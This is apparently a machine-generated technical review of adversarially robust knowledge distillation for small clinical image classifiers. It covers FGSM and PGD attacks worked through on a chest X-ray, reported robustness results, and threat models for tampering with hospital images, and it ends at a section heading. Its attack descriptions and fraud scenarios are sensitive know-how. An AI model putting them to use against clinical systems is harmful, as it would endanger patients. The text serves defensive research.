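# Distilling small, adversarially robust models from large networks for real-time clinical use

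## Adversarial examples, distillation and the clinical setting

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, called the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The student is often more accurate than the same small network trained from scratch, and it runs on cheaper hardware than the teacher. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, the degree to which a network's answers stay correct under small input changes chosen to make it fail. Adversarial distillation is intended to transfer both the teacher's accuracy and its robustness to the student.

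Small, adversarially robust models would be useful in medicine because many clinical devices have little computing power and a wrong reading can harm a patient. But most of the experiments use small photographs of animals and vehicles, and only a few use medical data, so results from one kind of data may not hold for the other.

### One altered chest X-ray

A chest X-ray classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each diagnosis. An adversarial example is an input very close to a real one that the classifier gets wrong. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define it this way:

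$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ the change to the image. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is its upper limit. A budget of 8/255, common in work on photographs, allows each pixel to change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

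The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) looks for such a change in one step. Training a network involves computing how the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer, depends on each weight, and then moving the weights to lower it. An attacker runs the same calculation on the pixels and moves them to raise the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

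Suppose an attacker has a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and can change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about 5/255. The attacker feeds the image to the network, computes the loss against the label "pneumothorax", and then computes the gradient of that loss, which has one number for each of the 50,176 pixels. Where that number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so the attacker changes a pixel at 0.50 to 0.52. Where it is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel to 0.48.

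Each of these changes is tiny, but they all increase the loss. Suppose every pixel's gradient has size 0.001. The loss then rises by roughly 0.02 × 0.001 × 50,176, or about 1.0, which lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 90% to about 33%. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and its typical effect on the loss would be 224 times smaller (the square root of the number of pixels), too small to notice.

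Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget $\epsilon$. With a budget of 0.02, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and always moves up reaches 0.520 after ten steps. An eleventh step would take it to 0.522, so the projection returns it to 0.520. PGD is usually a much stronger attack than FGSM, because FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point.

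Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). Their pneumothorax classifier, a standard 50-layer network called ResNet-50, had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, measured on unaltered test X-rays. After 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, its accuracy, now called robust accuracy, fell to 0%, with an average confidence of 100%. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and budget are reported with it. It can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it, since a better attack might find failures that PGD missed, so researchers also use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

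Scanner noise is a different problem, as the arithmetic above suggests. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, put the probability of an adversarial pattern arising by chance at near zero, so a model can cope well with a grainy detector and still collapse under PGD. Changes in patients or equipment are a third problem. A hospital with older patients or a new X-ray machine produces images that may differ from the training data by far more than $\epsilon$, even though no attacker chose the differences. Good robust accuracy at 8/255 gives no assurance about those images, which only a test on data from other sites can provide.

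### How badly medical classifiers fail

Finlayson and colleagues attacked two other classifiers. In the white-box attacks, they had full access to the model. In the black-box attacks, they trained a separate network with the same architecture, attacked that network, and then used the altered images against the target model.

| Task | Clean accuracy | PGD, white-box | PGD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
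| Diabetic retinopathy, retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| Pneumothorax, chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 87.6% | 0.0% | 37.9% |

Knowing the architecture gives the black-box attacker a real advantage. An attacker might plausibly have this knowledge, though, because most published medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few public networks.

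Smaller perturbation budgets also reduce accuracy sharply. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives second-hand accuracies of 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI at a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step. Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which medical images were more vulnerable than natural ones. An undefended classifier of photographs also drops to zero accuracy under PGD, so the difference, if it is general, is that attacks on medical images need less perturbation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* repeats a common explanation, that medical scans are highly standardised and have similar backgrounds.

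*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to redraw each X-ray slightly instead of adding pixel noise. For one network that reads several diseases, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.56 under PGD and to 0.49 under the new attack. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a single-disease task, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed what the image shows, in which case the classifier was not clearly wrong to change its answer.

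One of their PGD results also looks odd. On the single-disease task, white-box PGD lowered a ResNet's score only from 0.756 to 0.745. Undefended networks rarely withstand the attack that well, so a weakly configured attack seems more likely than a robust network.

### Who could alter the input

The attacks above assume that someone can change the image after the patient is scanned and before the model processes it. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security in healthcare AI, calls this testing data control and lists separately what the attacker knows about the model.

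To attack a heart monitor that sends its signal to a phone, someone would have to intercept the radio link, break any encryption, and alter the signal in transit. There is hardly time to run PGD on every heartbeat, so the practical choice would be a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed beforehand that works on many inputs. Computing it requires a copy of the model or a decent imitation. If the model runs on the device, anyone who buys the device may be able to extract it, which makes the white-box assumption more plausible for a small on-device model than for one on a guarded server.

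Hospitals store medical images in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Chang and colleagues note that criminals already exploit known flaws in these archives and in the outdated operating systems around them. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) notes that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, predates serious concern about security. An attacker in this setting needs write access to the stored images or to the queue that feeds the classifier.

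Someone with a financial interest in a diagnosis may be able to attack the model without breaking into the system. Clinicians can submit images and see the results, which is all that many black-box attacks require. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a dermatologist who perturbs photographs of borderline moles so that an insurer's classifier approves the surgery, and an insurer that perturbs mildly positive retinal images so that it pays for fewer operations. Insurers usually have little access to the model, so Chang and colleagues expect them to work with a partner. Patients who submit their own data through telemedicine also have an opportunity to attack the model.

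An attacker with write access can also use the cruder method of changing what an image shows. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a generator to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. The edited images fooled the classifier in 69.1% of the cases it had first read correctly, and five radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Robustness within a small perturbation budget does not help here, because the edited mammogram shows a different finding and reporting that finding is the correct output.

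As of December 2026, there is no credible public record of an adversarial attack on a working clinical model. Finlayson and colleagues said in 2019 that none had come to light in health care. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said that there are no published data on successful cyberattacks of any kind against radiology departments specifically. Chen also said that such attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of data. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes extortion by secretly corrupting archived images, but as something a future attacker might do.

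The one apparent exception, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), should not count as evidence. It describes a six-week attack on a chest X-ray system at a British hospital trust, with 340 to 400 altered images. The article is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no second report of the case has turned up. It also contradicts itself by reporting that the attack produced confident negative readings and that the vendor noticed it because scores had drifted towards the middle of the range.

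Ordinary crime against hospitals is common. Healthcare in Europe cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. Criminals do get into these networks, but nothing suggests that they have used adversarial examples once inside, though a subtle attack could go unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that scanners store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, which would expose later tampering whatever classifier the hospital used.

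### Adversarial training

The main defence that changes the model itself is adversarial training, which Dong and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right) \right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss on each training image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution. The outer minimization is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the perturbed images, with their original, correct labels. Both steps are repeated for the next batch, with new perturbations computed against the updated network. If the inner search is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

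Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image, the number that Rodriguez and colleagues used for chest X-rays, takes about eight times as much computation per update as standard training. It also reduces clean accuracy. Their ResNet-50 fell from 96.9% to 89.9% on unaltered X-rays, but it kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 10 (evidently in units of 1/255).

Adding a fixed batch of adversarial images to the training set takes less compute than full adversarial training, but it seems to improve robustness less. When Pal and colleagues retrained a multi-disease classifier this way, its AUROC under PGD rose from 0.50 to at most 0.60, compared with 0.80 on clean images.

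### Small networks and ordinary distillation

A clinic has several reasons to want a small model. A wearable has limited battery power. A bedside monitor has to raise the alarm even when the hospital network is down, and many scanners and microscopes come without a large graphics processor. Some hospitals will not let images leave the site, which rules out sending them to a large model in the cloud. A distilled student can be much smaller than its teacher and need far less computation. In one pairing tested on photographs in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), the teacher had 20 times as many parameters as the student and did 70 times as many multiply-and-add operations per image.

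Adversarial training works less well for small networks, at least on photographs. A robust classifier must give the correct answer for each training image and throughout the box of permitted changes around it. The boundary between classes has to bend around all these boxes, which takes more capacity than classifying only the images themselves.

The medical evidence is less consistent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy on chest X-rays under PGD at a budget of 1/255, while ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. They conclude that simpler models are safer, but the layer sizes they give add up to about 8.5 million weights for the five-layer network, so it is shallow rather than small. After adversarial training, their 8-layer ResNet beat the 50-layer one on chest X-rays (82.1% against 61.1%) but lost to it on retinal scans (47.3% against 68.0%).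 Which depth works better may depend on how hard the task is.

Distillation offers the small network a better signal to learn from. A normal training label says "pneumonia" and nothing more. The teacher's output, known as a soft label, gives a probability for every class. To get it, the teacher's raw outputs $z_i$ go through the softmax function, after division by a temperature $t$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

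Suppose the teacher's raw outputs for an X-ray are 6, 2 and 0.

| Class | Raw output | Probability at $t = 1$ | Probability at $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 98.0% | 45.1% |
| Fluid around the lung | 2 | 1.8% | 30.2% |
| No finding | 0 | 0.2% | 24.7% |

At temperature 1, the soft label barely differs from the hard label. At temperature 10, the classes are still ranked in the same order, but the student can learn that this X-ray looks more like fluid around the lung than a healthy chest.

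The student's own outputs go through the same function at the same temperature, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, it is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they part. A student that gave each class a third would score 0.99 at temperature 1 but only 0.03 at temperature 10. The training signal shrinks in much the same way, so the full loss multiplies the divergence by $t^2$ to restore it. A weight $\alpha$ then balances imitation of the teacher against the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label:

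$$\alpha t^2 \, \mathrm{KL} + (1-\alpha)\, L(\text{student}, y)$$

This loss has no term for adversarial attacks. Goldblum and colleagues tested distillation with it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their teacher, trained in the ordinary way, had 94.75% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The student, a small network designed for phones called MobileNetV2, had 93.53% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

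## Training a small model to copy a robust large one

The students that scored 0.0% under attack had copied a teacher that also scored 0.0%, so there was no robustness to pass on. When Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained teacher, the student kept most of the teacher's robustness without training on any adversarial examples. They then attacked the student during training, a method they called Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). The resulting student was more robust than the same small network after plain adversarial training.

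All of these experiments used photographs, mostly tiny ones from CIFAR-10, so none of the results come from a medical model. The robust accuracies from 2019 were measured against 20-step PGD (PGD-20) with a budget of 8/255.

### Copying robustness from clean images

In the simplest experiment, the student trained on clean photographs and the teacher's soft labels for them, with the weight $\alpha$ set to 1, which removes the true labels from the loss. Some of the teachers were WideResNets, which have many more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet. One of these was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image.

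| Teacher | Teacher clean / robust | Student | Student clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.5% / 44.5% | ResNet-18 | 76.1% / 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.5% / 44.5% | MobileNetV2 | 76.9% / 38.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.4% / 45.8% | MobileNetV2 | 92.5% / 5.5% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.9% / 56.6% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.7% |

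Ordinary networks may rely partly on faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can flip, and adversarial training may reduce this reliance. This would help explain why a student can become robust by copying a robust teacher. The teacher's soft labels would depend little on those patterns, so the student would gain little by using them to reproduce the labels.

The WideResNet results show that the effect is fragile. The adversarially trained WideResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18 but passed almost none of its robustness to its student. That student's clean accuracy was 92.5%, eight points above its teacher's and close to the 93.5% of the student with a non-robust teacher. A likely reason is that the WideResNet was large enough to fit its training images almost perfectly, so its soft labels for those images were nearly the same as the true labels.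 Copying them on clean images is then close to ordinary training. The weaker ResNet-18 probably made more mistakes and less confident predictions on the training set, so its soft labels gave the student information that the true labels did not.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, distillation on clean images transferred almost no robustness. A MobileNetV2 distilled from a WideResNet with 28.4% robust accuracy reached only 1.3% robust accuracy and 25.5% clean accuracy. Giving the true labels a weight of 5% raised clean accuracy to 75.9% but cut robust accuracy to 0.02%.

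The true labels have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Goldblum and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for the MobileNetV2 student of the ResNet-18:

| Weight on the teacher ($\alpha$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| 0.99 | 82.9% | 28.4% |
| 0.95 | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.90 | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 92.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 92.1% | 2.7% |

Giving the true labels a weight of 1% in the training loss lowers robustness by ten points. This is probably because the imitation loss gets close to zero once the student matches the teacher, while the label loss stays large on every image that the teacher gets wrong or is unsure about. The student can lower the label loss most easily by picking up the fragile patterns again.

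The student did better when it trained on more views of the images, scoring 32.1% without random cropping or flipping and 38.2% with both. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher raised the score only to 38.3% and took much more computation.

### Does the clean-image result hold up?

Two later groups got much worse results. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2 and got 92.6% clean and 6.0% robust accuracy. They also tried ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, using a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.003 (less than one brightness step). The teacher, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, kept 59.4% accuracy under this attack. The ResNet-18 student kept 1.5%, no better than the 2.0% of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. However, they weighted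 the true labels and the teacher equally in these runs, a setting at which Goldblum and colleagues had also found almost no transfer.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*. They reran clean-image distillation with $\alpha = 1$ and a temperature of 30, the value from the 2019 work. They attacked the students with AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and limited the overall length of the perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel. The students looked fairly robust when the attack used a temperature of 1, but their accuracy dropped sharply when it used 30. A ResNet-50 student kept 20.9% accuracy with one teacher and 2.8% with another, although both teachers had about 50% robust accuracy.

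Vaishnavi and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. They trained both the teacher and the student at temperature 30, which divides a network's raw outputs by 30, so the outputs must be about 30 times larger to reach the same confidence. If the raw outputs are 60, 30 and 0, the softmax at temperature 1 gives the top class a probability within about $10^{-13}$ of 1. The loss is then almost zero and barely changes when the pixels change, so PGD has hardly any gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples exist. The same kind of gradient masking made an earlier defence called defensive distillation look effective.

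This may not explain the 38.2%. Goldblum and colleagues used teachers trained with standard recipes and raised the temperature only for distillation. Since the loss divides both networks' outputs by the same temperature, a student that matches such a teacher should have raw outputs of ordinary size. They also ran clean-image distillation at temperature 1, where the problem cannot arise, and still measured 35.4%. Some robustness therefore probably transferred from that ResNet-18, but the effect depends heavily on the teacher, so a clinic could not rely on it.

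Other methods get more out of clean images by copying something besides the final probabilities. Vaishnavi and colleagues matched the activations in the layer just before the output. A ResNet-50 student trained this way from a smaller VGG11 teacher reached 47.2% accuracy under the AutoPGD attack, against 48.5% for direct adversarial training. When they swapped the roles, the VGG11 student reached only 23.7%, so the method does poorly when a small model copies a large one, which is the case that matters for small devices.

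Shao and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's input gradients, which describe the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Two networks can give the same output for an image but behave quite differently on slightly altered versions of it, and matching the gradients makes them agree on the slope as well as the value. Shao and colleagues prove that this can make a student as robust as its teacher, but the proof assumes that the student's training loss is exactly zero and that the networks are linear throughout the region considered. The method raised their MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.0% to 17.8% without reducing clean accuracy, which was 93.0% with the method, but adversarial training achieves far higher robust accuracy.

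### How ARD works

ARD makes one change to ordinary distillation. The teacher still gets the clean image, but the student gets an adversarial version of it and has to produce the teacher's clean output anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \alpha t^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\left(T^t(x) \,\|\, S_\theta^t(x+\delta)\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L\left(S_\theta^t(x), y\right) \right]$$

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(S_\theta^t(x+\delta), y\right)$$

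$T^t$ and $S_\theta^t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the only ones that change. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the clean training images through the teacher and save its raw outputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is only 500,000 numbers, though random crops and flips multiply the count.
2. Take a batch of images and attack the current student with PGD. Goldblum and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, within a budget of 8/255. The attack tries to raise the student's loss on the true label.
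3. Run the student on the altered images and compare its probabilities with the teacher's saved probabilities for the clean ones.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce the difference, then craft new adversarial examples against the updated student for the next batch.

Saving the outputs avoids rerunning the much larger teacher in every round of training. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which removed the label loss, but the attack in step 2 still needed the true labels.

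Suppose there are only three classes, the temperature is 1, and the image shows a cat. The last two columns below give the target probability minus the student's probability, which is how strongly the loss pushes each of the student's raw outputs up or down.

| Class | Teacher, clean image | Student, attacked image | Push from soft label | Push from hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
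| Dog | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Frog | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The attack has worked, since the student now prefers "dog". The KL divergence from teacher to student is

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.40} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.50} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.18$$

Plain adversarial training would use the hard label "cat", for a loss of $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$. In this case, training on either label raises the student's probability for "cat", but the soft label's effect is half as strong. Once the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and splits the rest as the teacher does, the soft-label loss is zero. The hard-label loss is still 0.36, and reducing it further means training the student towards complete certainty, even on an attacked image that looks quite like a dog. A small network may not have the capacity for that, and ARD only requires it to be as certain as the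 teacher was.

The soft label also contains information about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the attack had instead moved the student to 0.40 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.50 for "frog". The hard-label loss would still be 0.92, because it depends only on the probability of "cat". The KL divergence would rise from 0.18 to 0.51, because the teacher gives "dog" a much higher probability than "frog" for this image. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) uses the common name "dark knowledge" for this information about which classes are similar.

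In the ARD experiments, robust accuracy varied only between 48.8% and 50.4% for temperatures from 1 to 50, perhaps because the factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller divergence at high temperatures.

Goldblum and colleagues tried several other losses, but none made the student more robust. Adding a second imitation term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness. Adding the hard-label loss on attacked images also reduced robustness. Giving the teacher the attacked image instead of the clean one lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and crafting the attack to maximise the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Later methods used some of these ideas more successfully.

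### What ARD achieved in 2019

With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, ARD beat both kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| MobileNetV2 trained with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 83.6% | 44.8% |
| Clean-image distillation | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| ARD, $\alpha = 1$ | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| ARD, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 84.7% | 46.3% |

At $\alpha = 1$, ARD improved on plain adversarial training by 3.5 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 points in clean accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.95$, it beat TRADES on both measures. ARD also beat adversarial training under the four other attack setups that Goldblum and colleagues tried. The paper reports one number per model and no spread between runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

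The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where clean-image distillation had failed. ARD reached 27.6% robust accuracy, compared with 22.8% for adversarial training and 28.4% for the teacher. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as that of adversarial training.

ARD was also less sensitive to $\alpha$. The student's robust accuracy was 41.2% at 0.90 and 25.2% at 0.70, compared with 8.0% and 7.5% after clean-image distillation from the ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose to 90.6% over the same range. At 0.50, robust accuracy fell to 13.1% and clean accuracy reportedly fell to 83.0%. The 83.0% looks like a misprint or a failed run, because Shao and colleagues measured 91.7% clean and 20.7% robust accuracy with equal weights and the same kind of teacher and student.

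Anyone who uses ARD with $\alpha$ below 1 on a new task should check how the software computes the KL divergence. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in the notes to their code for *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* that the default version in PyTorch, a programming library, averages over the classes instead of summing. This makes the teacher's term ten times smaller for 100 classes than for ten. By the same arithmetic, the term would be five times larger for a heart monitor that only separates normal from abnormal beats than for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A value of $\alpha$ tuned on CIFAR-10 would therefore give the teacher's term more weight on the heart monitor task.

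Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2019 that a student can be more robust than its teacher. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.5% robust accuracy, while a MobileNetV2 distilled from it reached 50.2% and a second ResNet-18 reached 51.2%. But the teacher was weak for a ResNet-18. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.5% for one with plain adversarial training, under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. ARD may mainly have made up for the teacher's poor training. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 into another MobileNetV2, robust accuracy rose only about one point, from 46.9% to 48.0%.

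### How much of the robustness comes from the teacher

ARD can also use a teacher with no robustness, because the teacher is given only clean images, which an ordinary network classifies very well. MobileNetV2 students reached 42.5% robust accuracy with a naturally trained WideResNet as the teacher and 44.6% with a naturally trained ResNet-18.

Most of an ARD student's robustness comes from the attacks in its own training. Adversarial training without a teacher gives 46.9% robust accuracy, and the TRADES teacher raises that by 3.5 points. Naturally trained teachers lower it by two to four points but raise clean accuracy from 80.5% to about 84%.

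Maroto and colleagues found the same pattern with a related loss. They used ResNet-18 for both teacher and student, showed the attacked image to the teacher too, and mixed its output with the true label. The mixing matters more here than in ARD, because the attack can fool a non-robust teacher and turn its output into a wrong target. Robust accuracy in their experiment is under AutoAttack, which is harder than PGD-20:

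| Teacher | Student clean accuracy | Student robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.2% | 47.0% |
| Naturally trained | 86.3% | 44.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.7% | 47.7% |

A hospital with an accurate but non-robust classifier could therefore use it as an ARD teacher and still get a student with some robustness. On this evidence, though, plain adversarial training would make the student more robust, and the existing classifier would mainly help keep clean accuracy high.

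### Training time and Fast-ARD

Training with ARD takes as long as adversarial training, because both need ten extra gradient calculations per batch for the attack. On one consumer graphics card (an RTX 2080 Ti), Goldblum and colleagues measured 41.1 hours for each method and 5.1 hours for clean-image distillation. These figures exclude the WideResNet teacher, which must be trained first.

Using a weaker attack during training is a simple way to save time. With four PGD steps instead of ten, the student had 84.3% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 gives almost the same accuracy but needs more than twice as many gradient calculations, and Goldblum and colleagues recommend reducing the number of steps over changing $\alpha$.

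Fast-ARD goes further and removes the separate attack. Like "free" adversarial training, it uses one backward pass through the network to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The method replays each batch $m$ times in a row. On each replay, it uses the pixel gradient to move the perturbation one step and the weight gradient to update the student, then carries the perturbation into the next replay. It makes $200/m$ passes through the dataset instead of 200, so the student gets the same number of updates as in ordinary distillation.

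| MobileNetV2 trained with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training, $m = 4$ | 82.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Fast-ARD, $m = 4$ | 83.5% | 37.1% | 5.2 |
| Free adversarial training, $m = 8$ | 72.3% | 28.0% | – |
| Fast-ARD, $m = 8$ | 76.4% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
| ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% | 41.1 |

The teacher helps much more in Fast-ARD than in full ARD, adding 14 points at $m = 4$. But Fast-ARD still loses 13 points of robustness to save 36 hours of training. That seems not worthwhile for a medical device, since a manufacturer trains the model once and may then use it on thousands of patients. Fast-ARD makes more sense for trying out many designs before a final full run.

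In Goldblum and colleagues' tables, the MobileNetV2 distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher on clean images had slightly higher robust accuracy than Fast-ARD, 38.2% against 37.1%. This contradicts their statement that Fast-ARD beat the most robust MobileNetV2 they got from clean-image distillation. Fast-ARD did have much better clean accuracy, 83.5% against 76.9%.

### How much smaller the student is

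| Network | Parameters | Multiply-and-add operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (teacher) | 46.2 million | 13.3 billion |
| ResNet-18 (teacher) | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion |
| MobileNetV2 (student) | 2.3 million | 187 million |

The student has about 5% of the WideResNet's parameters and does about 1.4% of its multiply-and-add operations. Its robust accuracy is about six points lower than the teacher's, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower. The reductions in size and computation come entirely from the choice of MobileNetV2, which is just as small after plain adversarial training, but ARD makes it 3.5 points more robust than that training does.

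These counts are for 32-by-32-pixel images. A 224-by-224 X-ray has 49 times as many pixels, so the same network would need roughly 49 times as many operations unless its designers shrank the image in the early layers. Operation counts are also only a rough guide to speed, which depends on the hardware and software too.

### Later reruns

ARD is still a standard baseline, and it has kept its advantage with a moderately strong teacher. Li and colleagues retrained everything on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet teacher whose robust accuracy was 57.8% under 20-step PGD and 54.3% under AutoAttack.

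| MobileNetV2 trained with | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.0% | 49.2% | 45.1% |
| TRADES | 81.0% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| ARD | 81.8% | 52.5% | 48.7% |

ARD's gain over adversarial training is 3.3 points under PGD, close to the 3.5 points from 2019, and 3.6 points under AutoAttack. Since the gain does not shrink under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, gradient masking is unlikely to be the cause. In the same comparison, newer distillation losses beat ARD by up to about two points under AutoAttack.

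With much stronger teachers, the advantage disappears. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used two public models as teachers, with 63.4% and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their ARD students, again MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, reached 41.5% and 41.2%. Without a teacher, plain adversarial training reached 41.5% and TRADES reached 46.5%.

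## Changes to the training attack and to the teacher's signal

ARD combines an attack that uses the true label with a loss that uses the teacher's output on clean images. Later single-teacher methods change the attack, the loss, or both.

In the table, $T$ and $S$ are the outputs of the teacher and student, $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The table omits temperatures and shows ARD with $\alpha = 1$.

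| Method | The attack maximises | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019) | $L(S(x+\delta), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ |
| RSLAD (2021) | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta)) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x))$ |
| IAD (2021) | $L(S(x+\delta), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta)) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ |
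| AdaAD (2023) | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ |
| IGDM (2023) | Same as the method it is added to | That method's loss, plus a term that matches changes in output |
| MMARD (2025) | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$, plus a term that matches angles |

All scores for these methods come from small photographs, mostly from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracies are AutoAttack results unless PGD is named.

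### Soft labels in the attack

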